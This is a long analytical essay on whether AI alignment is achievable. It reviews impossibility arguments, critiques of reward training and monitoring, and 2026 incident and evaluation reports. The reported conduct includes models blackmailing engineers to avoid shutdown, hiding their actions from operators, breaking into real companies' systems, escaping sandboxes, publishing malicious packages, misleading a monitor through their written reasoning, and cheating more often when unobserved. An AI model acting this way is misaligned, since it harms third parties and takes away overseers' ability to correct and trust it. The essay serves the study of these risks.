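2. Systems become harder to predict as they become more intelligent, and beyond some point nobody may be able to predict them.
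3. Beyond that point, nobody could align them.

We can test this on a chess program that is stronger than any human. A beginner can't predict its moves, since if she could, she would play as well as it does. But if she knows what the program is trying to achieve, she can predict that she will lose. The stronger the program is, the more certain she can be of this, even though its moves become harder to predict.

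Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this objection with the example of the Go program AlphaGo, and reply that we can't know a system's aim without already predicting its behaviour. If an aim is just a pattern in behaviour, as when we say that rabbits like carrots because they eat them, we have to know the behaviour first. If the system learned its aim in training, it may have learned the wrong one. A robot trained to find a red square in a maze might have learned to seek red floors instead, and could start painting every floor red once it has paint. Engineers could avoid this problem by writing the aim directly into the system, but nobody knows how to do that with modern AI. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn's shorter restatement, adds that people can discover a chess program's aim by running it, but that this is too risky with a potentially dangerous AI.

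This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. The robot with the red paint is not very intelligent, so the difficulty now comes from not knowing what a system has learned, rather than from a gap between a weaker mind and a stronger one. Arvan raised the same problem about functions that fit all the evidence so far. Misjudging a system's aim does more harm if the system is more intelligent, and such a system may be better at hiding its aim, but neither makes the aim impossible to discover.

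Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also offer an argument that no simple procedure could predict whether even one particular highly intelligent system will be safe.

1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty what it will decide before it has deliberated.
2. If a simple procedure could predict whether the system's decisions will be safe, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply the procedure to itself and predict those decisions.
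3. So there is no such procedure.

The chess program is a counterexample here too. It can't predict which move it will choose without searching, but its programmers can prove that the move will be legal, because the program chooses from a list of legal moves. The program could check that proof itself before it started searching. A system can therefore verify that its decision will have some property before it works out what the decision will be. Safety might be such a property, although safe actions in the world are much harder to list than legal moves on a chessboard.

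Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that their argument does not apply to predictions that are merely probable. Someone can be fairly sure, without thinking it over, that they won't have ice cream tonight. The argument therefore counts only against provably safe AI. They reply that when the stakes are this high, a probability is useful only if it comes with a proven margin of error, and that they know of no reliable way to get one for the systems likely to become generally intelligent. That is a serious criticism of existing methods, but it does not show that better ones are impossible. They say their argument should not discourage safety research, but they want people to consider seriously that AGI might never be safe to build.

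### Machines that maintain themselves

The philosopher Forrest Landry and his collaborator Remmelt Ellen are willing to suppose that developers succeed in aligning a superintelligence. They argue that it would not stay aligned. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, named after their theory, describes a self-sufficient machine ecosystem that is compatible with biological life as "impossible in principle". *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* gives the argument in nine steps, which reduce to these:

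1. No system can foresee or correct all the effects of its own parts.
2. A machine that repairs, upgrades and copies itself will therefore end up with some parts that spread more than it intended.
3. Natural selection favours those parts.
4. Holding them back would take more control than any system can have.
5. Machines need conditions that are deadly to living things, and can outcompete them.
6. So the machines will eventually destroy all biological life, whatever values they started with.

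Some of this is logic or established science, and some is a forecast.

| Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Parts that copy themselves faster become more common. | Close to a logical truth, if the copies inherit the difference and nothing removes them |
| If holding such parts back takes more control than any system can have, some will escape control. | Logic |
| Silicon melts at about 1,400 °C, which would kill a person. | Established science |
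| Holding the parts back does take more control than any system can have. | Unproved premise |
| Selection among the machines would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem within 500 years. | Forecast by Landry |

Most of the dispute is about the unproved premise. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* leaves the proof for elsewhere, and readers who called the premise the crux asked where they could find one. A defender answered that people first needed to understand the argument's overall shape. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen describes a research field meant to verify impossibility theorems of this kind, so the proof still needs to be checked.

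In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen argues that a machine's control methods can't constrain most of the effects its parts have on the world, while selection can act on any effect that helps a part persist or spread. Even if so, a controller doesn't need to track every effect if it can stop altered parts from being copied. One critic suggested that many copies of an AI could check one another's software and switch off any copy that had changed.

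For simple errors, the critic has a strong quantitative case. Suppose each copy of a stored value has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted on any day, the copies fail independently, and the system resets every copy to the majority value each night. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong on a given day is about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance of even one wrong majority in a million years is about four in a billion.

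Ellen replies that methods for correcting flipped bits do not extend to vaguer faults, such as unforeseen interactions between automated factories. Checks also remove only the faults they can detect, so the rest can spread. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of whether AI could preserve an institution's values for millions of years, also notes that error correction does not protect a system whose values change because it has correctly learned something new. It suggests restarting systems from their original state, having less-informed copies supervise more-informed ones, and putting difficult decisions to a majority vote. It judges it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift this way. This is also a forecast, but it shows that the premise about control needs a proof.

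Even the claim that disaster will happen eventually needs support. If the chance of disaster is small but stays the same every year, disaster becomes almost certain in the long run. But if the chance is one in a thousand this year and halves every year after that, the total never exceeds one in 500, however long the machines last. Landry and Ellen therefore have to show that the risk does not fall quickly enough to keep the total low as the machines get better at correcting themselves. Ellen supports Landry's estimate of 500 years by pointing out that machines can reproduce hardware within days or months and can reuse existing software. These are reasons to expect selection to be fast, but they don't show that it would overcome the machines' self-correction.

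The claim about incompatible needs is also weaker than it sounds, because chip factories already melt silicon in furnaces while people work nearby. Ellen agrees that temperature can be controlled and worries more about countless subtler conditions machines might come to need. Whether those conditions would have to cover the whole planet is another empirical question.

### What one good mind would prove

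Anyone who claims that no powerful system could be aligned has to rule out every possible mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who thinks alignment is possible in principle, pointed out that these minds include human beings, "some of whom are nice and wish they were nicer". The passage, which Yampolskiy quotes, suggests an argument that an aligned and highly capable system could exist.

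1. Some people have good values and act on them.
2. A human brain is a physical system, so a powerful enough computer could simulate one.
3. A simulation of a good person would act on the same values, and could think much faster than she does.
4. So a system could be both aligned and more capable than any human.

Ellen objects that simulations based on imperfect brain scans "wouldn't be human anymore". That is a problem for anyone trying to build a simulation, but the argument only requires that an accurate one be possible.

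If the argument works, it refutes the claim that high intelligence and good values can't go together. It also counts against the idea that we must predict a mind in detail before we can trust it. A woman's friends can be confident that she won't poison them at dinner without being able to predict what she will say. But the example does not show that developers could produce such a mind by training a neural network, or recognise one if they had it. It also does not answer Landry and Ellen, since the simulation would run on hardware that somebody or something has to maintain.

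The example also judges AI by a human standard. Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, argues that expectations for the safety of AGI should draw much more on what we know about animals and humans, the only general intelligences that exist. Good people sometimes lie, lose their tempers and make terrible mistakes, so none would pass Yampolskiy's test of 100% certainty. They also disagree with one another, so someone would have to decide whose idea of goodness counts before calling the simulation aligned.

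Beyond showing that an aligned mind could exist, *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that people could find an adequate solution to alignment "given sufficient time and effort". Developers may be able to test an AI in thousands of simulated situations, read its thoughts and design it to pursue a goal more single-mindedly than any human does. But this forecast is for a relatively easy version of the problem. The AI need only be about as intelligent as a human, and the institution that controls it is powerful enough to ban unsafe rivals, so it can use slow and expensive methods. Success under those conditions would not show that people could govern a mind far more intelligent than their own.

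We also don't know whether good values would survive a great increase in ability. A simulated person who thought 10,000 times as fast as we do would live through 27 years every day. Nobody has seen what that would do to a kind person, or how she would behave once nobody could stop her. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that human values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. A simulation need not get hungry or old, but it would come across many new arguments. Copies of the same person might also conflict, because each would care about its own happiness.

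Designers might do better with a mind they built to be stable. *The Explosion Afraid of Itself* (2026) proposes an architecture meant to preserve alignment as a system improves itself, though someone must first align the system. One working example would refute the claim that values can never survive self-improvement. But a system that stayed good while becoming a thousand times more capable might still stop being good during the next thousandfold increase.

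## The case that today's methods are not up to the task

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible but expects it to fail because nobody will find a solution in time. In 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and he began by saying that none of the difficulties on it was impossible to overcome. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the methods that turned out to work. Those methods might even be simple. Researchers built neural networks from complicated and fragile units for decades before they adopted ReLUs, which are simpler and work much better.

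### One attempt, against the clock

Yudkowsky would also accept imperfect alignment, provided the AI could do one enormous and useful job with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. Pointing out that alignment need not be certain therefore doesn't answer his argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. AI will not stop improving at the human level, and a sufficiently capable system could kill everyone.
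2. Developers cannot let a system do that and then correct it. They have to train it where mistakes are survivable and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to situations where they are not.
3. Some problems may first appear in those situations. For example, a system might behave well only until it could win a conflict with humanity.
4. Present methods shape what a system does, but they give developers no reliable way to choose its aims or read them from its parameters.
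5. Somebody will build such a system before long. If the leading developer holds back, Yudkowsky expects about five others to have the same capability two years later.
6. So the first attempt that matters will probably use methods that do not work, and nobody will get a second.

The fourth step has some support from small systems. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a game-playing agent that developers rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Yudkowsky's example is evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced people who invented contraception.

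Evidence could count against any of these steps, since none is a theorem. The second is hard to dispute, but the third and fourth are claims about how learning systems behave, and the fifth is a forecast about companies and governments.

Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". It argues that AI's abilities are not limited to the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. As evidence for the first claim, it points out that Go programs went in one year from never having beaten a professional to never losing to the strongest. But it holds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

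The inadequacy of today's methods is enough to justify halting development, even if alignment is possible. An airline grounds a plane with a faulty engine even though it knows that good engines exist. A halt justified this way should end when the methods become adequate, whereas one based on impossibility would have to be permanent. Its supporters therefore need to explain what evidence would satisfy them. They also need a halt that works. Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that restraint by the leading companies would only delay the deadline for solving alignment unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere.

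### Training by reward

Many current methods grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text written by people, and ask people to compare its answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and can then score any answer. The developers then repeatedly adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The reward model stands in for the human raters, who could never read enough answers.

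In 2023 Stephen Casper and colleagues divided the problems of this method into tractable and fundamental ones. According to the summary in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026), the tractable problems include faults in the reward model, while the fundamental ones arise because people cannot reliably judge work that is beyond their ability or whose results take a long time to appear. Even the fundamental problems are limits on training by human judgment, so they do not apply to work that a computer can check, such as a formal proof.

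Since then, developers have begun rewarding models for finishing long tasks as agents, which makes it harder to judge how the models did the work. They also give models written principles to reason about and train them on documents about how AI behaves. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* cites a finding by Tice and colleagues that invented documents about misaligned AI made models behave worse, while documents about aligned AI might help.

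There is also evidence that reward training can teach more than the behaviour it rewards. OpenAI mixed a small amount of data on beneficial traits into ordinary reward training, and the model improved on dozens of separate tests, including tests of deception and harmful advice. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that common fixes can leave misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts.

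### When a rule becomes a price

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that rewards cannot teach an agent to obey a rule unconditionally. Their example is an agent that negotiates a deal by email and must never disclose the private messages it handles. For a person who holds this rule, closing the deal is no reason to disclose a message, though a threat to somebody's safety might be. Rewards can only penalize disclosure, so an agent may still disclose a message if the deal is worth more than the penalty. Training also applies the penalty only when somebody notices the disclosure.

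Suppose developers score 100 negotiations. A closed deal earns one point, and a disclosure that reviewers notice loses 20. Ten negotiations stall and can close only with a disclosure, which reviewers would notice in six of the ten.

| Policy | Deals closed | Disclosures noticed | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never disclose | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Disclose whenever it saves the deal | 100 | 6 | −20 |
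| Disclose only when nobody would notice | 94 | 0 | 94 |

Training makes policies more likely the more reward they earn, so it favours the agent that discloses in secret. Once deployed, agents mostly act without being scored, and the training records contain no evidence of what they do then. Baum and colleagues add that no experiment could provide this evidence, because any violation it recorded would no longer be unnoticed.

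This improves on Arvan's argument about functions that fit all the evidence. Arvan's hidden liar fits the evidence no better than an honest model, but the agent that discloses in secret earns a higher reward than the honest one, so we have reason to expect training to produce it.

The strength of this reason depends on details that developers control. In the example, disclosure is worth the risk only if the chance of getting caught is below one in 20. If reviewers secretly checked one in ten of the negotiations they now miss, it would no longer be worth it. Baum and colleagues reply that a big enough gain would still outweigh the risk, and they are right, since a deal worth three points would be enough. Deployed agents may face far larger gains than any in training.

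Developers could also reward an agent for honestly reporting that it is stuck. One point for each honest report would raise the first policy's score to 100, equal to the third's. Baum and colleagues recommend a change like this and expect it to make violations rarer but not impossible. They note, however, that developers push agents to persist because agents otherwise give up on tasks they could have finished.

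The most doubtful step in the argument is the inference from how training works to how the trained agent thinks. A reward changes a model during training, but the model need not weigh rewards when it acts. Children who get into trouble for biting usually become adults who never consider biting anyone, rather than adults who would bite for a large enough gain. Baum and colleagues accept that something similar could develop in a model, but reply that nothing in the training selects for it and no test of behaviour could confirm it. That is a good reason not to rely on this outcome, but it does not show that the outcome never occurs, and they do not claim that every trained model complies only when watched.

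Baum and colleagues want software outside the model to remove the forbidden option, which confirms that their argument applies only to a particular method. An agent with no access to a file cannot read it, whatever it has learned. In the email case, the software could hold every message to an unauthorised recipient until a person approves it. This would not stop the agent from paraphrasing a secret in a message to an authorised recipient. They admit that only trained detectors can look for such paraphrases, and that an agent under pressure has a strong incentive to search for the detectors' mistakes.

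### Almost zero

Dutt and colleagues study training that makes some answers less likely without ruling any out. One common form turns a model's old probability for an answer into a new one by the rule

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr),

where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly the reward counts. Since e^(βr) is always positive, every answer that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. In particular, if the original model could give a harmful answer to some prompt, so can the trained one.

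The theorem is correct, but it does not establish how likely the harmful answer is. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, β is 1, and all harmless answers earn the same reward.

| Reward for the harmful answer, compared with the others | Chance of the harmful answer after training |
|---|---|
| The same | 1 in 100 |
| 10 lower | About 1 in 2 million |
| 20 lower | About 1 in 48 billion |

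Language models normally give every possible string of text some tiny probability. In this sense, even a model trained only on recipes could produce the plans for a bomb. Developers can stop a model from choosing its least likely words by setting their probability to exactly zero, and the theorem does not cover methods that do this.

Attackers are the more serious worry because they search for prompts that are likely to produce the harmful answer. Training that makes this answer extremely rare on ordinary prompts may reduce it much less on the prompts attackers find. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens, because the theorem holds equally for strong and weak training.

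Dutt and colleagues also argue that filters with a limited number of queries let some harm through. Suppose a filter with perfect judgment has to choose one of four answers, each with an independent 1% chance of being harmful. All four would be harmful only once in 100 million times, and a filter that may refuse to answer could avoid harm even then. In tests of much cruder filters, based largely on keywords, the harmful share of one large model's answers fell from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. Dutt and colleagues describe this as levelling off above zero, but it was still falling when they stopped. They say explicitly that they are not claiming alignment is impossible, and they suggest changing what a model can represent or how it reasons.

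### How a limit on one method becomes a limit on all

Yao's *The Alignment Trap* makes the larger claim, but not consistently.

| Part of the paper | What Yao claims |
|---|---|
| Opening argument | "perfect AI safety through ML" is logically impossible. |
| Introduction to five proofs | Each is enough to demonstrate "the impossibility of alignment". |
| Discussion | The results are "not a declaration of impossibility". |
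| Ways forward | New kinds of system might be safe by construction. |

Yao makes the change between the opening argument and the introduction to the proofs, by dropping both "perfect" and "through ML". The opening argument could only limit systems that learn rules from examples, so the five proofs would have to extend that limit to all other systems. The proof that safety is hard to verify does apply however a system is made, but it is about checking a system, not building one.

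The other proofs do not extend it either. One shows that a system learning from real events needs about a million of them to encounter a one-in-a-million disaster, but a system could also learn in simulation, as pilots do for engine failures. According to another, the world's laws and taboos contain too much information for a network to store, but a system could look up the law, as lawyers do. According to a third, training for capability generally makes a system less safe, because learning broad patterns weakens exceptions. This is a conjecture that experiments could test.

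The remaining proof is that safe policies have measure zero, so a search would never find one. Yao illustrates it by drawing 50,000 simple policies at random. Of these, 186 (0.372%) had less than a 1% chance of causing harm, so random sampling found policies that were good enough by this standard without any training.

Yao also proves that for any list of alignment techniques, some system exists that none of them can align. But as with Rice's theorem, a developer only has to align the system she is building.

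Elsewhere Yao draws the general conclusion from a definition of AI as technology for situations where nobody can list every way a system can fail. Safety engineering requires such a list, so Yao argues that no AI system can meet its standards. But engineers can already use exact solvers to verify small neural networks in embedded controllers, as Agarwal noted, so Yao would have to say that those networks are not AI.

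### A route to safe motivations

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky, but he starts from the same difficulty. In a talk, Carlsmith (2025) called it "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can test an AI only in situations where it has no chance of taking over, and must then trust it in situations where it could.

That alone does not worry him much. He is confident that his friend Bob would not shoot him if given a gun, even though Bob has never had the chance. Engineers landed people on the Moon on the first real attempt, after testing as much as they could beforehand. AI is harder for several reasons. People may be unable to judge what a superhuman system is doing, or to make it behave well even when they can judge it. Testers cannot stage some situations in advance, and nobody fully understands how the systems think. Most worrying, an AI might deliberately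 undermine the tests, a problem engineers do not face with nuclear reactors.

Carlsmith divides the solution into four steps.

1. Get the AI to follow instructions wherever it is safe to test.
2. Make sure that it is not faking.
3. Learn enough about how AI systems generalise to be rightly confident that it will also follow instructions where a failure would be catastrophic.
4. Give it instructions that rule out seizing power.

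Carlsmith's main reason for hope in *Giving AIs safe motivations* is how much developers can learn from an AI's behaviour, since they can test it far more thoroughly than they could test any person. He imagines a button that summarises how an AI behaves across all the situations in which testing is safe. Researchers could press it after every change to the training and develop a theory of what each change does. Other AI systems could do much of this work.

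He considers faking the hardest problem, because an AI that fakes well behaves just like a safe one. Researchers could create deceptive models on purpose and practise detecting them. Baum and colleagues object that deception planted by researchers may be much easier to recognise than deception that survived training because nobody could detect it.

### Which premises the pessimists reject

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training produces a complicated mix of strange drives. They say an AI with such drives would most want a world of no value to humans, and that a superintelligence could bring that world about.

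Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, doubts that the drives must be so strange. Evolution could not make our ancestors care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it, whereas models learn early in training what people mean by honesty. He still finds it quite plausible that the drives will be alien. His main reply, which would apply even then, is that developers need an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, not one whose long-term goals they would trust to run the world. He thinks strange drives could be good enough for that. Image classifiers make mistakes no human would make, and people still find them reliable enough to use.

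Yudkowsky's 2022 list rejects several premises of this plan.

| Premise | Yudkowsky's objection |
|---|---|
| An AI can do difficult work and still accept correction. | Avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal. Training an AI to accept it is like teaching a calculator that 222 + 222 = 555, and will fail on new problems. |
| Good behaviour in tests is evidence about dangerous situations. | A deceptive AI would pass the tests, and a jump in ability could break many safeguards at once. |
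| AI systems can help to align their successors. | People cannot check plans they do not understand, and AI systems set to watch one another might cooperate against us. |

Carlsmith complains that pessimists treat bad behaviour by current models as evidence that alignment is hard, but do not treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. Treating them differently is partly justified, because a model that misbehaves in a test certainly has a fault, while one that behaves well may have recognised the test. Good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence, but it is still evidence, and it is stronger if the model could not tell it was being tested.

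Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay on alien drives, does not believe that present methods are good enough. He says that his four steps are not a detailed plan that would work with high confidence, and that the first three require significant scientific progress. He thinks it would be "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems to turn down power if they have strange drives. If people ever had to, he would want them to use those systems' help to get out of that position quickly.

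## What tests and incidents can show

Carlsmith and Yudkowsky disagree about how much developers can learn from situations where a model's mistakes are survivable. In the second half of 2026, developers published a lot of evidence from such situations, much of it about their own models' failures.

### The model OpenAI cancelled

GPT-6.1 Astra was the deceptive model that Stuart Russell was glad to see scrapped. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), based on an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, reports that the model did not follow its operators' instructions closely enough, took actions beyond its task without asking permission, and tried to hide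 what it had or hadn't done.

OpenAI's training produced a model that deceived its operators, which supports the inadequacy claim. But its researchers noticed in time and the company cancelled the launch, which is how a safety check ought to work. How many faults of this kind the tests miss matters more, and we can't estimate that from a cancellation, because it happens only when somebody has found the fault.

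### Seven runs on the real internet

Anthropic has provided better evidence about missed faults, because its own tests failed to catch some. In September 2026, it published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours and did not use the cybersecurity filters that Anthropic puts on its released models.

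| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, but stopped when it realised that they were real. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. |
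| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke its own practice machine, tried eight times to give up, and then broke into someone else's system. |

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. The transcripts were the same, but researchers had since rerun the model from particular points in them, after changing what it saw there.

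Here are the results for Opus 4.7, which had already worked out that the company was real.

| What researchers added | How often the model went on to access the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company's web address was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| A note in the instructions prohibiting access | 0% |

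More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, but a clear prohibition stopped the model completely. Unprompted, the model raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of the re-runs. Developers can act on this finding, for example by training models to ask whose system they are in.

The results for Mythos 5 are more worrying. When researchers made its surroundings look more real, it acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model, given the same computer outputs one at a time, were much more likely to recognise them as real. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue its task.

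The model's written reasoning also misled a monitor, a second AI model that reads transcripts and flags bad behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about half when researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Its testers had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted area. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

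However, Anthropic found that the filters on its released models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. The models also kept to the exercise they had been given and never tried to hide what they had done. So the incidents support the claim that present alignment is not good enough for a skilled hacking agent with no filters and an open connection. They are much weaker evidence about a model that helps someone write a cover letter.

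### Newer models and better scores

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents and tested eight of its models in them. In one, the model could finish the exercise only by going outside the permitted area, and researchers counted the runs in which it took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. In another, the model could finish an ordinary coding task only by escaping its sandbox, the closed environment in which it works.

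| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 on both tests. But Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Mythos 5 on the sandbox test and much better on the hacking test, so no single number measures how aligned a model is. Anthropic adds that the absolute rates are probably too high, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

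The improvement continued with Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5.

Another experiment suggests that rewarding cheating in training is one cause of such behaviour. Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. None of the eight production models carried out the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in environments that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. If cheating in training leads to hacking in this way, developers can reduce the hacking by fixing the training, and Anthropic believes it has begun to do so.

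Another incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests models before their release. During an AISI hacking exercise in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No harm resulted. Anthropic and AISI each investigated, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree on whether newer models behave better because their training improved or because they know they are being evaluated.

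### Training that carries over

The clearest evidence that training can improve a model's behaviour, and not just its test score, comes from experiments on older Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a fault Anthropic had found the year before. In fictional dilemmas, models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research, or framed someone for a crime. Anthropic's companion post, *Teaching Claude why*, reports a blackmail rate as high as 96% for Opus 4.

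The simplest remedy is to train a model on examples of good behaviour in dilemmas like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues tried this on Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with training on other data. They measured the amount of data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training data | Misaligned behaviour, averaged over three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
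| Much the same dilemmas, with the AI also explaining its values | 3% |
| The same with 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of an AI advising people on their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The conversations in the last row worked as well as 28 times as much data copied from the test. This is surprising because they look little like the test. In them, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, while in the test the AI has to act. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, and when researchers left out the rewriting, the misalignment rate rose to 19%.

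In a separate experiment, training on texts about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

They also found that a good score can mislead. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the rate on the test but did not improve results on a separate set of audits. Anthropic had trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on such dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, yet it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training.

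Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, which show that some training carries over to unfamiliar situations. Lindsey's complaint is that much of it doesn't. At the moment, developers mostly have to train a model to find out whether the training will carry over.

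### How much a clean record rules out

If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. A model with failure rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing all n tests. When p is 3/n, that chance is close to e^−3, or about 5%. If the rate were any higher, the model would fail at least one test more than 95% of the time.

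After 100,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. If people use the model ten million times a day, that bound still allows up to 300 failures a day. There may be none, but 100,000 tests are too few to distinguish between these possibilities.

The bound also assumes that somebody would notice any failure. In a separate study of cheating in its own tests, AISI calls its counts lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. If a monitor catches half the failures, the bound doubles, and the same clean record is consistent with up to 600 failures a day.

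The assumption that the tests resemble real use is harder to defend. Researchers have published several counts of one general kind of misbehaviour, unauthorised actions against outsiders, and the rates differ greatly.

| Where researchers looked | Runs with such actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 481 million Anthropic transcripts of many kinds | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| 141,006 Anthropic test runs that could have reached the internet | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
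| AISI's hacking exercise with Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Anthropic's simulated exercise with Mythos 5 and no permitted solution | | 82% |

The first row comes from the September assessment. Anthropic gave the number of test runs in its July report, and TechSpot counts six runs among the three incidents Anthropic disclosed then. The AISI figure is from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The comparison is rough because the first two rows mix several models and the last counts simulated harm. But a model misbehaves in certain uncommon situations, and most of the difference in rates comes from how many of them each sample contains.

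For example, suppose that one use in 50,000 puts a model in such a situation, and that it then does harm 80% of the time. Ten million uses a day would lead to 200 such situations and 160 harmful acts. If testers drew 100,000 tests at random from ordinary use, they would expect only two such situations and would have about a one in five chance of seeing no harm. If they ran ten tests of that situation alone, their chance of missing the fault would be about one in ten million.

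Ten well-chosen tests can therefore be more useful than 100,000 random ones, provided someone thinks of the situation to test. Agarwal's bound on testing describes an extreme version of this difficulty, in which the danger lies wherever the tests are sparsest. Anthropic has now added the situation it had overlooked to its standard tests, and warns that the suite probably has other gaps.

### When the model suspects a test

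Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that somebody may be testing it, further weakens the evidence from a clean record. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, says that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

This does not show that either model behaved differently as a result. Mythos 5.2 was in an evaluation, and a careful agent might often consider that possibility. To interpret the figure, we need to know how often the same model has the same thought during real work, and whether it changes what the model does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this by examining whether models can distinguish tests from real use and whether they tend to do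 so.

A small experiment suggests that a model's behaviour can change greatly when it thinks it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the general-use version of the same model, a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one added line stated that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The blogger tested only one task, over a couple of days, and calls the work very tentative. But the method is right, because it changes only what the model has reason to believe.

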